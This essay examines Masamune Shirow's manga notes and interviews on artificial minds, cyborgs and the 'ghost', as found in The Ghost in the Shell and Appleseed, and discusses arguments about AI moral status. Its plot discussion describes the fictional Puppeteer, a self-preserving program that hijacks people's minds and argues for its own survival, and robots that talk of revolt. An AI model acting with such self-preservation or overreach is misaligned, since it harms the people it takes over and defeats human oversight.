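# Masamune Shirow on Machines and Minds: His Manga Notes, Afterwords and Interviews

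## Masamune Shirow, his manga and the record of what he has said

Masamune Shirow is the pen name of a Japanese manga artist, born in Kobe in 1961, who wrote and drew *Appleseed* and *The Ghost in the Shell*. Most of his manga, or Japanese comics, are science fiction about police officers, robots and people with machine bodies. He studied oil painting at the Osaka University of Arts. By his own account in Dark Horse Comics' *Masamune Shirow* (1995), he had never bought a manga magazine before a college friend drew him into self-publishing, and he taught in a high school for the first five years of his career. He stayed in the Kobe area when most successful artists moved to Tokyo, and he draws without assistants. In *An Ambient Masamune Shirow Space*, Frederik Schodt, an American writer who helped to translate *The Ghost in the Shell*, calls him "a very private person" who allows no photographs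 of himself.

Shirow is much less private in his manga. In the margins and at the back of the volumes, he writes notes in his own voice about the technology, the characters' motives and what a mind might be. These notes and a small number of interviews make up most of the public record of his opinions on artificial intelligence.

### The books and their world

Shirow published *Black Magic*, about a world ruled by a giant computer, in the fanzine *Atlas* in 1983, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Shirow Masamune*. Seishinsha, a small Osaka publisher, reissued it in 1985 and that year also published the first volume of *Appleseed*, which reached four volumes by 1989. *Orion*, a fantasy that mixes gods and magic with physics, came out as a book in 1991. *The Ghost in the Shell* began in a magazine of the Tokyo publisher Kodansha in 1989 and became a book in October 1991, with an English translation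 in 1995. The two later volumes were published out of numerical order. *The Ghost in the Shell 2: Man-Machine Interface* came out as a book in 2001 and *The Ghost in the Shell 1.5: Human-Error Processor* in 2003, although the stories in *1.5* had appeared in the magazine between 1991 and 1996.

The first volume opens in 2029, in a Japan where many people have a cyberbrain, a brain fitted with implants that connect it to computers and networks. Micromachines, microscopic devices inside the body, link the nerves to the computers. People can also replace part or all of the body. Shirow uses the word "ghost" for whatever makes a being a mind or self, as distinct from the body that carries it. He chose his English title in homage to Arthur Koestler's book *The Ghost in the Machine*.

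Motoko Kusanagi, a cyborg whose whole body is artificial, leads the officers of Public Security Section 9, a police unit that hunts hackers and terrorists. The unit works with Fuchikoma, spider-like robots with AI. Its hardest case is the Puppeteer (the Puppet Master in the films and in some translations), who commits crimes by taking over other people through their cyberbrains. The Puppeteer turns out to be a program built by a section of the Foreign Ministry. It is housed in a robot body and claims to be a living being. Near the end of the volume, it asks Kusanagi to merge with it, and she agrees and they merge. *Man-Machine Interface* takes place about five years later and deals with the results of the merger.

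*Appleseed* takes place later still, a hundred years after the events of *The Ghost in the Shell*, according to Shirow in Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about "Ghost in the Shell" #01*. By then a world war has left much of the planet in ruins, and the soldier Deunan and her cyborg partner Briareos come to Olympus, a city that people run with the help of a central computer and a large population of artificial humans. Shirow describes all these works as parts of one "overarching universe". According to SF Encyclopedia, this is doubtful because the stories contradict one another in too many places to make a single future history. It is safer to treat each book as a separate thought experiment than to assume that a rule in one applies in another.

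### The record, in date order

Shirow's author's notes are the easiest part of the record to find, since they appear in his books, which are in print in English. Tsuyoshi Katsurada, his editor at Kodansha since 2001, explained why Shirow writes them to the reporter Tommy in 2025, in *Vast and profound, bold and precise, philosophical, mystical and scientific*. Any manga has to show things that could not happen, he said, and Shirow wants the reader to know that he had a reason for drawing them that way. Katsurada cheerfully admitted that ordinary readers do not really understand some of the notes.

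Shirow's notes can be hard to date because he adds and corrects a great deal between magazine and book. A remark in volume 1.5 may come from the early 1990s or from 2003. The English editions of the first volume also differ, so page numbers from one may not match another. Shirow cut two pages of a sex scene from the 1995 edition and reworked the page before them. Dark Horse restored the scene in 2004, but Kodansha's later reprints went back to the shorter version.

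The earliest interview that can be traced to a publication is by Toren Smith, whose company Studio Proteus produced the English versions of the manga. Awesome Engine's *Toren Smith's Time Machine* places it in the eighth issue of the British magazine *Manga Mania*, from February 1994, and notes that the magazine dated the conversation to October 1994, eight months after the issue went on sale. My guess is that October 1993 was meant. Smith also put the interview on his company's website, but the easiest place to find it now is probably an old copy of the magazine.

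In 1995 the American publisher Dark Horse interviewed Shirow to introduce him to its readers. A fan site hosts the full text in English. Dark Horse did not record how it conducted the interview, but the long asides in brackets suggest that Shirow answered in writing. The questions cover his career, his working methods and the money in manga, and barely touch on machines. Shirow never mentions the earthquake that wrecked much of Kobe in January 1995 and destroyed his house, so he may have answered before it.

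Later that year he talked with Mamoru Oshii, the director of the first *Ghost in the Shell* film, for *Weekly Young Magazine*, ahead of the premiere. The same magazine featured him in a column called "Red Pig", and the French publisher Glénat sent him questions about drawing technique. English readers know all three mainly from a short description by the magazine's editors in 2023. The editors say that the talk with Oshii stayed on the film and avoided the manga, that the column was about the work of a manga author and reached his stories only at the end, and that the Glénat questions left the stories out. They do not date the column or the Glénat questions, except to place Glénat last. If their description is fair, a reader interested in Shirow's ideas about AI loses little by missing these pieces, though a conversation about that film can hardly have avoided the subject entirely.

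The best-documented interview is Schodt's *Masamune Shirow* (1998). Schodt met Shirow in the lobby of a Kobe hotel on 28 January 1998, after almost a year of arrangements, and taped the conversation. He believed that he got the meeting only because he was one of Shirow's translators. Two men from Seishinsha sat in, and one of them, Shirow's friend and editor Shigehiko Ogasawara, answers a question himself, so a careless quotation can attribute his words to Shirow. Schodt had written the piece for the American magazine *Wired*, which did not run it. A shortened version came out in *Manga Max* in December 1998, and the full text is on Schodt's website. Its advantage over the rest of the record is that the interviewer knew the books line by line and made the translation himself.

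AnimeNation's *Masamune Shirow Interview Online* reported a short interview on Kodansha's English website at the time of *Man-Machine Interface*, about the foreign edition and Oshii's second film. That report is the easiest record of the interview to find. In January 2005 the American magazine Animerica (2005) printed the first part of an interview about a computer-animated film of *Appleseed*. That part survives in a fan's transcription. Asked how much research went into his notes, Shirow described it as "vast yet shallow".

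The long interview on the franchise's official website was published in English in three instalments in 2023. The second and third, Young Magazine's *#02* (2023) and *#03* (2023), are dated 31 October. The editors present it as the first in-depth interview with Shirow about the manga *The Ghost in the Shell*. That may well be right, since Schodt had asked more about robots, networks and Japan than about the plot. But their supporting list of earlier interviews is incomplete, as it omits those made for English-language readers by Smith, Dark Horse, Schodt and *Animerica*.

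Shirow said more in public than usual in 2025, forty years after *Appleseed*. The Setagaya Literary Museum in Tokyo held the first large exhibition of his work from April to August that year. The catalogue is itself a useful source because it reprints the commentary displayed there as well as the drawings. yonghow (2025), in *The World Of Shirow Masamune Manga Exhibition Catalog Art Book Review*, describes a 192-page softcover in Japanese, sold at first only to visitors, and warns against confusing it with *Shirow Masamune Art Works In The Shell*, a book of illustrations from the same months. According to Kodansha's *The Exhibition of The World of Shirow Masamune* (2025), online sales began on 28 November 2025.

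Two newspapers also interviewed him that year. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese daily, published an interview that English readers know through extracts in *Ghost In The Shell Creator Prefers The Sequel Film Over The Original*, on the entertainment site ComicBook. The translation is rough. One sentence about Oshii's films compares the first film with itself, and Shirow appears to cite a work by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem called *Are You Alive?*, which is probably the story known in English as *Are You There, Mr. Jones?* Such passages are a much better guide to his general meaning than to his exact words. The other paper, Nikkei Asia, questioned him by email and printed his replies in English, partly as quotation and partly as paraphrase, in *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator*. The business site KrASIA has republished the article. It is his fullest statement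 about present-day AI, though its title is firmer than any of the answers it quotes.

### Whose words they are

Shirow's notes are as close as a reader comes to his unprompted thinking, and he had time to choose his words. But each note belongs to one page of fiction, and often explains or qualifies what he has drawn there. In the merger scene, for example, Kusanagi sees the Puppeteer as an angel. Nikkei Asia mentions a note in which Shirow suggests that she may have imagined it. Someone who read only the picture might conclude that Shirow believes a higher order of being awaits humanity, but in the note he keeps a plainer explanation open. Because he was commenting on one panel, the note doesn't show that he holds a general theory of visions.

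Shirow can range more widely in interviews, but somebody else picks the subject. When Schodt asked whether he was trying to fuse science with religion, Shirow replied that he was not doing so consciously, then offered some thoughts on why it might look that way. It was Schodt who raised the idea that this fusion is a theme of his work. Shirow was wary of the exercise. "Cartoonists are ultimately just cartoonists," he said in the same conversation, and he was content to give opinions as long as people took them as one individual's.

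Shirow's characters may not speak for him. The Puppeteer's argument that it is alive is the best-known passage in the manga, but the Puppeteer wants something from its listeners, and Shirow had to make the argument persuasive for the story to work, whether or not he accepted it. His remarks on other characters show that dialogue can serve practical purposes. He told Young Magazine that he needed the detective Togusa to explain things because the veterans around him would never bother. He also told the magazine that the Fuchikoma are the only characters he allows to act as if on their own, so their opinions about robots are weak evidence of his.

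Text printed around the story can mislead in the same way. The English *Appleseed* carried a message assuring readers that most of the technologies in the comic already existed, "at least in germinal form", but it was written by Smith, the translator, rather than Shirow.

The films are further removed from Shirow. Kazunori Itō wrote the screenplay of the 1995 film, and Schodt judged the result "more Oshii's than Shirow's", without the jokes that run through the manga. Shirow does not seem to mind. In 2023 he told Young Magazine that each director brings separate themes, and that the animated versions respond to his manga as "answers" instead of retracing it. In Pen's *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time*, Kamiyama, who directed the television series *Stand Alone Complex*, says that he had expected more scenarios in which AI asserts its autonomy. It would be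 a mistake to read this expectation back into the manga.

Even the newest series, whose makers set out to follow Shirow as closely as they could, is no evidence of what he thinks. The studio Science SARU began broadcasting it in July 2026. Its director, who works under the name Mokochan, has never met Shirow. Automaton's *The Ghost in the Shell director says he prayed* (2026) reports that Mokochan reread the manga for about a year and a half, treated it as "scripture" and refused to alter any event in it. When a problem came up, he would pray to an imaginary Shirow, formed from his reading, and after about three days an answer would appear. Mokochan said that by then it no longer mattered to him whether the answer came from his own mind or from the book.

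Shirow did have a part in the production. The producer Kōhei Sakita told Loveridge (2026), in *Creator Masamune Shirow Trusts Science SARU Team*, that the studio shares scripts and storyboards with Shirow, who checks them and trusts the team with the creative work. So he may have seen a given line and let it stand, but that doesn't mean he wrote it or agreed with it. He also told Nikkei Asia that he had not asked for the closeness to his drawing style.

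The difference matters most where the series touches on AI. Colbert (2026), in *‘The Ghost in the Shell’ Director, Character Designer on Keeping Motoko True*, asked about the studio's stance on AI in animation. Mokochan replied that the manga deals with the mysterious part of the human being, so the team preferred to draw by hand. The character designer, Shūhei Handa, gave much the same reason. Shirow's own comment on the series, in the press release that Anime News Network's *The Legendary Cyberpunk Sci-Fi* carried in April 2025, does not mention AI. In a few sentences, he works out whether this is the fourth adaptation or the tenth, apologises for the age of the manga and hopes that people will enjoy watching. A fan who read only the interview could easily believe that Shirow himself objects to AI art.

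## What the manga notes say about technology, ghosts and machine minds

Readers who want Shirow's opinions without a director or interviewer in between have to turn to his manga notes. The notes fill more than 30 of the just over 350 pages in the complete English edition of the first *Ghost in the Shell* volume, according to *Ghost in the Shell (manga)*, a page on the fan-written Ghost in the Shell Wiki. In them, Shirow discusses hacking, artificial organs, the diet of cyborgs, the death penalty, spirit mediums and the rotation of the universe.

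Writers in English usually paraphrase the notes, but Carl Wilson quotes one in an essay for Fanbase Press. In that note, to the chapter "Junk Jungle", Shirow discusses Japanese aid to the rest of Asia and thinks it "probably best" to regard the aid as compensation for what Japan did there in the past. A paraphrase could easily have lost the "probably". Most of the notes below are known to English readers in paraphrase, so the gist is fairly reliable, but the wording may not show how sure Shirow was.

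### What the notes are for

Tommy found an enlarged page of *Orion* at the 2025 exhibition as hard to follow as its explanation. When they discussed it, Shirow's editor Katsurada, who believes the notes are there to justify the impossible things in the drawings, joked that readers need an instruction manual for the notes as well. Herpich, an artist who read or reread nearly all of Shirow's manga during the pandemic, wrote in *Impressions of Shirow Masamune* (2021) that he felt the footnotes in *Orion* made sense only to someone who already understood what Shirow was explaining.

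Katsurada's explanation cannot cover every note, since the one about aid to Asia does not justify anything in a drawing. Kuryaev (2025), in *Functions of author’s commentaries in the manga “Ghost in the Shell”*, gives a fuller account, listing four functions. The first is to remind readers that they are holding a book and let them choose how to read it, for instance by following the action first and reading the commentary later. The second is to let Shirow write short essays on science, religion and technology, where he can state his philosophical points more clearly than in the story. The third is to move attention from the plot to the world around it. The fourth is to change the author's role from a creator who decides everything to a reporter who records a world that runs by its own laws. Kuryaev's article contrasts Shirow's notes, which remain secondary to the story, with the commentary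 in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, which dominates the text, and in David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest*, which is as important as the text.

Shirow writes some notes as an essayist and others as a reporter on his fictional world, which affects how much they can reveal about his beliefs. In one note he explains how the family of a character called Yano learns of his death and what the authorities would disclose. He is reporting there, not giving his opinion on how a state should treat the bereaved. In the note on aid to Asia, he is plainly giving an opinion about the real Japan. The notes on technology are harder to classify, because a rule about hacking in 2029 might be a forecast or something he invented for the plot.

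Shirow did not always keep his commentary to the margins. *Appleseed Hypernotes* (1996) includes a 12-page piece called "The Ghost in Machine Head", which Herpich describes as a string of scenes mixed with character designs and Shirow's digressions. Kuryaev's account fits the first *Ghost in the Shell* volume much better than it fits this piece.

### Hacking, artificial bodies and robots

In a note on the future of hacking, Shirow suggests that an intruder could copy information from a cyberbrain without anyone detecting it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim finds nothing missing. The same would be true of memories if a computer could read them.

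The hackers in the story go further by writing to the brain as well as reading from it. In "Junk Jungle" a garbage man unknowingly helps to hack the cyberbrain of a minister's interpreter, and the police then find they cannot remove the false memories from an accomplice's mind. A character says that the information in a simulation or a dream is real and an illusion at the same time. This claim, made in dialogue, is much larger than the one in the note.

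Shirow's most practical notes are about artificial bodies. He begins the chapter on building a cyborg by telling readers to read *Biomaterials – An Approach to Artificial Organs*, by Yoshito Ikada. In another note he traces the story's 3-D viewing room back to the "crude" golf simulators of his own day. He thinks the first cyborg food would have been pills or a paste, and that it would have met psychological needs as well as physical ones. Presumably a brain used to eating would still expect meals after the stomach was gone.

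His note on Kusanagi's appearance, which Fanbase Press cites to page 156 of the Kodansha edition, is practical in the same way. She is "deliberately designed to look like a mass-production model" so that she will not attract attention. In the chapter about building a cyborg, Kusanagi wonders whether she died long ago and is now only an artificial personality, and imagines a maker coming to recall her as a defective product. Shirow's stated reason for her common face is that it is useful in her line of work, though readers may be inclined to see it as a symbol of that fear.

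The Fuchikoma talk of revolt in a short chapter of their own. *Who Is The Real Motoko Kusanagi?* (Ruh, 2017) describes them as naive comic relief that also adds to the manga's discussion of what counts as life. In his note on their maintenance, Shirow writes that they need fresh neurochip fluid every two months, although they are not entirely biological robots. A reader could infer that a revolt would last about two months unless the robots also seized the fluid supply, but Shirow is not known to have made this point.

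In one story in volume 1.5, criminals hack a hostage's brain and use the hostage to operate an assault tank. Herpich reports that Shirow concedes in the same volume that the tank does not really need a pilot, and complains that he never explains why the criminals would risk such a valuable hostage in it. Shirow probably put the hostage there because a person in danger makes a better story than an empty tank. His concession may date from the early 1990s, when the story first ran, or from the 2003 book. It would be less impressive in 2003, because armed drones were in use by then.

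The obvious source for *Appleseed* is the *Databook* (1990), a guide with maps, chronologies and commentaries. Herpich found these mildly interesting and preferred the short story in the same volume. He mentions no comment by Shirow on the computer that helps to govern Olympus, the city's artificial humans or surveillance. He did notice that characters in the first volume keep referring to a "council", while the *Databook* has no council and calls a group of old men the "legislature". Since the human institutions are this unclear, it would be rash to infer a theory of government by computer from the plot and attribute it to Shirow.

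### What a ghost is

Shirow wanted *Ghost in the Shell* as his main title, but the magazine asked for something flashier. He came up with *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, roughly "Mobile Armored Riot Police", and asked for the English phrase to appear too, even if only in small print. Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) inspired the English phrase. Koestler took his title from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who coined "the ghost in the machine" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to mock René Descartes's theory that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing inside the body.

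One of Ryle's objections was that if the mind were a hidden, immaterial cause of what people do, nobody could ever observe it in anyone else, and so nobody could tell another person from a robot. *An Examination of the Human Soul that Dwells within the Machine* (Endo, 2009) quotes the passage. Koestler agreed with Ryle that the mind is not a separate thing living inside the body, but he thought that the behaviourists, psychologists who studied only what they could observe from outside, had reduced people to biological machines. He proposed instead a hierarchy of layers, in which older and more primitive parts of the brain can overpower reason. He also left more room for mystery than Ryle did. In another passage that Endo quotes, he warns that a scientist who loses the sense of mystery can still be an excellent technician but is no longer a savant.

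*The Ghost Outside Its Shell* (Komel, 2016) places Shirow in this line of critics of Descartes. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki's philosophy page gives a more exact definition of a ghost, which it attributes to Shirow. By this definition, a ghost emerges once a system has become complex enough, and the brain is only one part of that system. If a surgeon removes an organ, the nerve that served it stops signalling, and the part of the ghost that depended on it disappears unless a machine perfectly reproduces the organ's signals. Kusanagi's brain is her only remaining natural organ, so she keeps her ghost only because her artificial body imitates the signals of all the missing ones.

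The Wiki gives no volume or page for this definition and mixes the manga with the animated versions, so the definition isn't reliable as a quotation from Shirow. It does fit his note on cyborg food, where he also assumes that a mind still needs what its old body provided.

By this definition, the Puppeteer has a fairly good case for having a ghost. The government calls it a program designed for self-preservation. The Puppeteer denies being an AI and describes itself as "a life-form spontaneously created from the sea of information". When its opponents object that it is merely programmed to preserve itself, it answers that human DNA is no different. If complexity is all a ghost requires, it does not matter that the system began as software.

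But Komel and the Wiki also describe the ghost as what distinguishes a human from a robot, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. If a sufficiently complex robot can have a ghost, having one doesn't prove that someone is human. The characters face this problem when they examine the Puppeteer. Shirow's own view of the Puppeteer's claim is less clear. Ruh and Wilson both discuss the Puppeteer at some length, but neither cites a note in which Shirow accepts or rejects its argument. His definition, if the Wiki reports it correctly, allows for the claim but doesn't confirm it.

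The religion scholar Akira Masaki explains people's fascination with the question differently. In Pen's *The Spiritual Dimension of ‘Ghost in the Shell’*, he connects it with Japanese animism and the belief in *tsukumogami*, spirits that inhabit objects. This may well help explain why Japanese readers could accept a program with a ghost. It explains Shirow's own idea less well, because a spirit can live in a very simple object, while a ghost, by the Wiki's definition, needs a complex system.

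### The angel in the merger scene

The note on the angel matters because a reader who skips it may understand the ending differently. The Puppeteer begins with a practical argument. If it makes exact copies of itself, a single virus could destroy all of them. If it makes copies with small variations, they will reinforce each other's weaknesses when they merge. It therefore wants to combine with somebody unlike itself, so that both of them change. This non-supernatural argument resembles a biologist's explanation of sexual reproduction.

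Shirow then draws the Puppeteer as Kusanagi sees it, as an angel. There are several possible explanations. The Puppeteer may belong to some higher order of being. It may be a program that has chosen an impressive way to present itself. Or Kusanagi's mind may have given an angel's form to something that has no appearance of its own. We can't tell from the drawing which is right, because a real being and a vision can look the same on the page.

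In his note, as Nikkei Asia paraphrases it, Shirow only suggests that Kusanagi may have imagined the angel. Given that possibility, his drawing of the Puppeteer with wings doesn't prove that it is divine. Kusanagi's perception is unreliable anyway, since her mind is linked to another at that moment and hackers in her world can implant false memories.

Even with the note, Kusanagi still merges with the Puppeteer, and *Man-Machine Interface* still follows what comes of it. In 2025 Shirow compared the merger with smartphones. But the note weakens the reading in which she rises into a sacred order. Endo sees the end of Oshii's film as the start of an "initiation into a spiritual world", and may be right about the film, which is Oshii's work. Komel, who writes about the manga too, calls the Puppeteer "a god made man" because it pours itself into a robot body. That comparison doesn't depend on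 the angel, although the angel would have been its best illustration. Ruh criticizes the merger as a deus ex machina, in which the Puppeteer suddenly turns up to free Kusanagi from her duties. An angel suits that kind of rescue almost too well, and Shirow may have felt that he had to take back some of the religious suggestion.

In the same volume, Shirow has a note on mediums, people who claim to speak for spirits. He believes that they are tapping into a "phase" of the universe that synchronises with their own functions, not talking to a god who resembles a human being. He explains channelling by cyborgs through *kikō*, the life energy of Chinese breathing exercises, and wonders whether it is related to the voices that some people with schizophrenia hear. As with the angel, he accepts the experience but doubts that a heavenly person is behind it. This does not make him a sceptic, because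 the explanation he offers instead is a good deal stranger than a hallucination. The comparison with schizophrenia can also be used against his explanation, because if a brain can produce voices by itself, a medium's voices do not need a source in the universe.

### Whether a ghost can leave its body

Several critics believe that Shirow rejects any split between mind and body. *Shirow Masamune and the Predictions of "Ghost in the Shell"*, an essay on the website Nippon.com, makes the case most directly. According to the essay, Shirow does not believe a ghost can be removed from the body, and he sees the brain, the body, the city, nature and space as one complex network. The essay connects this view with two Buddhist doctrines: that no eternal soul exists apart from the rest of reality, and that all phenomena depend on one another. It names *Orion* and *Man-Machine Interface* as the best examples.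 It sums up his outlook in two slogans, "Reject mind/body duality" and a warning against ranking information above the body. Both appear in quotation marks, but they are the critic's summary, not quotations from Shirow's notes.

Ozawa (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Libertin of the Void*, arguing that once Kusanagi has fused with the Puppeteer, the old division between a soul and the body that contains it is no longer useful. However, Ozawa writes mostly about the films. The essay's most vivid evidence for a network that takes in whole cities is a speech from *Innocence*, Oshii's second *Ghost in the Shell* film, in which Kusanagi's colleague Batou compares a city to a huge external memory.

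The notes support part of the critics' view. A ghost that shrinks when the body loses an organ cannot be a separate substance, and a medium who synchronises with the universe is part of a larger network. Hacking also supports their view, although it looks at first like an objection. It would be odd if a criminal could rewrite a non-physical mind through a computer connection, but if the mind is something that a physical system does, anyone who can tamper with the system can tamper with the mind.

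Moving a ghost is the harder problem. Kusanagi ends the first volume in a male body. In *Man-Machine Interface* her successor, Motoko Aramaki, jumps between at least half a dozen bodies she keeps around the world, and Herpich remarks that distance is only a minor annoyance to her, like a delay on a connection. The Nippon.com essay nevertheless recommends this volume, along with one other work, as proof that a ghost cannot leave the body. Shirow considered a punning title for the volume, replacing the last character of *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, meaning "unit", with another *tai* that means "body". He dropped the idea, but he must still have had bodies in mind while drawing a heroine who changes them so easily.

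The contradiction is smaller if the critics' claim is split into a weaker and a stronger version. Shirow may hold the weaker one, that a ghost always needs some body or system to run on. This fits everything Aramaki does, since she is never without a body for long, and the Puppeteer too needs a network or a robot. The stronger version, that a ghost cannot survive apart from the particular body it grew up in, is false in his stories. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki describes a position in between, in which a ghost tends to deteriorate when it moves because the new system differs from the old one, and most transfers with a technical fault fail. Copying has worse results. In the chapter "Robot Rondo", a company copies children's minds into robots, and by the Wiki's account a copy is always inferior and the original always dies. So the body matters a great deal to a ghost in these stories, but a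 good enough substitute will do. This is close to functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

One detail does not fit even this milder version. According to the Wiki, courts in Shirow's future examine a convict's brain. If a material defect caused the crime, doctors repair it and the convict goes free. If the ghost was to blame, they remove the part of the brain that communicates with it. The Wiki again gives no source, so the detail may come from a note on punishment or from a fan's reading of one. But if Shirow did write it, he imagined a ghost that can be guilty even when the brain has no defect, and that communicates with the brain through a part surgeons can remove. This resembles Descartes's view that the soul acted on the body through a small gland in the brain.

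## What he told interviewers about robots, computers and his own stories, 1995 to 2023

In 1998, Schodt was surprised to learn that the creator of *The Ghost in the Shell* did not use the Internet. Shirow was keen on computers and carried a tiny mobile phone, but he got his science from books, magazines, television programmes and occasional visits to local universities. His favourite reading at the time was about insects. The scientific terms in his work do not always refer to real science. Shirow laughed when Schodt confessed that he had once spent days in a library looking for a term from the manga, only to learn that Shirow had made it up.

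### Computers as magic

When Shirow explained why his stories seem to mix science with religion, he began with computers. Most people know that if they put something into the box, they will get a particular result, but they cannot say why. They "in effect treat the computers like magic". He thought that science and magic are starting to feel alike to anyone who isn't an expert, though he did not think they are the same thing.

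The argument depends on experts knowing what is going on, which was a fair assumption about most computers in 1998. It is a weaker assumption about neural networks trained on data, because even the people who build them often cannot explain a particular answer.

Shirow described the religion in his work as closest to animism, with gods who stand for nature and no all-powerful God. His example was a dragon that rises from a pond to heaven and makes rain fall. He said this was the same phenomenon as water evaporating and later falling as rain, described in different words, and he played with the idea in *Orion*. The evaporation description is more useful because only it helps anyone predict the weather. Shirow would probably have agreed, since he called such stories almost fables. He went further in his note on mediums, where he offered a "phase" of the universe as an actual explanation.

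### Emotions and jumping spiders

Schodt told Shirow about the Mukta Institute, where the roboticist Masahiro Mori and other scientists used Buddhism to stimulate research. Mori believed that people could understand themselves better by developing robots. Shirow had not heard of the institute but liked the idea. He said that building a humanoid robot shows how much of a human being we can copy, and therefore how much we understand. He thought the robots of the time showed that people understood only muscles and bones.

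Shirow found emotions a harder question. If they are chemical, as some people say, he asked, "what are we?" He thought our sense of being more than chemicals may indicate that other factors are involved. This is weak evidence, because people might have the same feeling even if they were only chemicals. He concluded only that there was room for a lot more research. He also expected robots to come much closer to humans once engineers gave them something that works by chemical reactions, such as a new kind of "bio computer".

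Many of Shirow's robots look like spiders, partly because he likes spiders and partly because engineers long considered two legs too unstable for a robot. He used to spend a lot of time watching jumping spiders, which hunt without webs. He described them as "close to being robots with a goal programmed into them", and added that they may be thinking and seem quite intelligent. So he doesn't assume that a creature with a built-in goal cannot think. The Puppeteer's opponents in the manga seem to assume this when they dismiss it as a program designed to preserve itself. Shirow is closer to the Puppeteer on this point, although he was talking about spiders and didn't mention the Puppeteer.

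### "A human made of different materials"

When Schodt asked whether robots and cyborgs would one day be full members of Japanese society, Shirow replied that it would be great fun but that he did not expect to live to see it. He then asked whether a robot that can live with humans as an equal is still a robot. "Perhaps it's just a human made of different materials," he said, and laughed.

He was half joking, but his remark contains an argument. A robot might one day be able to live with people as an equal. Anything that can do so has whatever makes us human, except perhaps the material, which does not count. Such a robot would therefore be human.

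Shirow only said "if", so he can accept that no robot may ever meet his starting condition. But "on an equal basis" is vague. A robot could hold down a job and keep up a conversation without feeling anything, and many people would then deny that it was their equal. Shirow's argument therefore needs a restriction that the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) adopt in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They consider only AIs with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must justify it. Some possible AIs would not differ from us in any relevant way, so those AIs would deserve consideration similar to ours.

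The next step is the weakest, because something can be our equal without being human. If aliens could think and suffer as we do, we might owe them equal treatment without counting them as human. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument for equal consideration doesn't require calling the AI human. Shirow could have said "person" instead, and perhaps he did, since he was speaking Japanese and the common word *ningen* can mean either.

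Whether the material matters is still disputed. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and challenges the assumption that computation is enough. Shirow's remark about the bio computer, made earlier in the same conversation, slightly supports Seth's view, because if robots need chemistry to come close to us, their material seems to matter. The two remarks are compatible only if Shirow cares about what the chemistry does, and another material could do the same.

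Schwitzgebel and Garza take roughly that position. They think a being's body affects its moral status only through its psychology and its social relationships. One of their arguments could almost be about Kusanagi. They argue that if a small part of a person is replaced with an artificial part that contributes to the person's psychology in exactly the same way, the person's rights stay the same. Repeating this until nothing natural is left produces an artificial being with full rights. Anyone who sides with Seth will reply that the person might stop being conscious at some point during the replacements.

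In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel objects that it is not always clear which property of living things computers lack, or why it should matter. In a note to his book *AI and Consciousness*, he responds to the suggestion that the property is metabolism by saying that AI systems might have metabolisms too. These objections give people who are sure Shirow is wrong some reason to be less certain, though they don't prove him right.

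Shirow also made the question easier by starting with a robot that is already our equal. In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) thinks we are likely to build AIs whose status is debatable. We may then sacrifice real human interests for things without interests worth the sacrifice if we treat them as persons, or do them grievous wrong if we don't. Shirow's remark doesn't help with such AIs, because people would still be arguing about whether they were our equals.

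### Lawsuits, slow laws and money

Shirow told Schodt that factory robots, which cannot think, already coexist with people, and that robot vacuum cleaners would seem much more human-like. He foresaw a practical problem with true humanoids: "What happens when the robot trips and injures the kid? Imagine the lawsuits..." He describes an accident rather than a revolt, and it could happen whether or not the robot had a mind. He had just suggested that an advanced robot might be human, but he did not ask whether the family would sue the robot or its maker.

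He expected the public, at least in Japan, to accept micromachines, genetic engineering and the other technologies in his manga without much trouble. He said people there like to have what everyone else has, so a new product spreads quickly, but everything stops if something goes wrong when it is introduced. He expected the law to take far longer, and gave the example of organ transplants, which the Japanese had argued about "for ever and ever" and which were only just becoming possible.

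His editor Ogasawara added that phones and computers had met no resistance because they had not really hurt anyone. Shirow agreed, and said that things get much more complicated when a technology affects the body directly, as when people start talking about injecting micromachines. He was taking back part of his forecast, since he had just predicted that people would accept micromachines, among other things.

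He thought an anti-technology movement was unlikely in Japan, where people worried more about schools, the legal system and welfare. He believed technology is a problem only in how people use it. That is hard to reconcile with his own example of the robot that trips, since nobody has misused it. He gave a less simple view in Animerica in 2005, saying that the good and bad sides of a concept are often two views of the same thing.

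Although he did not use the Internet, he also made a good guess about how pictures would change communication. He said the Japanese judge one another's real intentions from small signs, such as the tone of a voice on the phone or even the time of day someone calls. Once pictures were involved, he predicted, everyone would start posing for the camera, and it might be even harder to tell what people meant.

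In his strongest political statement, he said that if technology is to be useful to everyone, we will have to do something about the growing gap between rich and poor. Otherwise, he said, the worst part of capitalism, in which the strong always beat the weak, will get worse. He wanted "some sort of compassionate capitalism" with more social guarantees. He did not want to go back to socialism, but to find a more balanced system between the two. He gave no details and hoped that experts would work on it.

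After remarking that cartoonists are just cartoonists, he said in the same answer that audiences are responsible for making sure the opinions they hear are expert ones based on solid data. By that standard, his views on law and economics are those of a thoughtful layman, and he does not seem to have wanted them treated as more than that.

### Borrowed ideas and visible cables

Shirow has never claimed to have invented the technology in his stories. In 1995 he told Dark Horse that he doubted anyone can create anything completely new, because some past experience or memory always triggers an idea. Computer brains, special forces units and the pairing of women with machines had all been around before him. He compared his work to cooking, where two people can use the same ingredients and produce different flavours. In 2023 he told Young Magazine that reality had caught up with several of his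 ideas because technicians had worked hard to change the world, and he had seen what they were doing and thought it would be good in a story. He had been buying the magazine *Nikkei Science* on and off since 1974.

Shirow drew the cable plugged into the back of the neck, the best-known image in *The Ghost in the Shell* manga, because readers had not understood the hacking scenes in *Appleseed*. In Young Magazine's second instalment, he says that *Appleseed* already had police robots hijacked by wireless, and control-room operators hacked through their eyes as they looked at a screen. Mobile phones were not yet part of readers' lives, and a wireless signal is invisible on the page, so he switched to a wire that everyone could see. He had already thought of wireless hacking, so it would be unfair to count the cables as a failed prediction.

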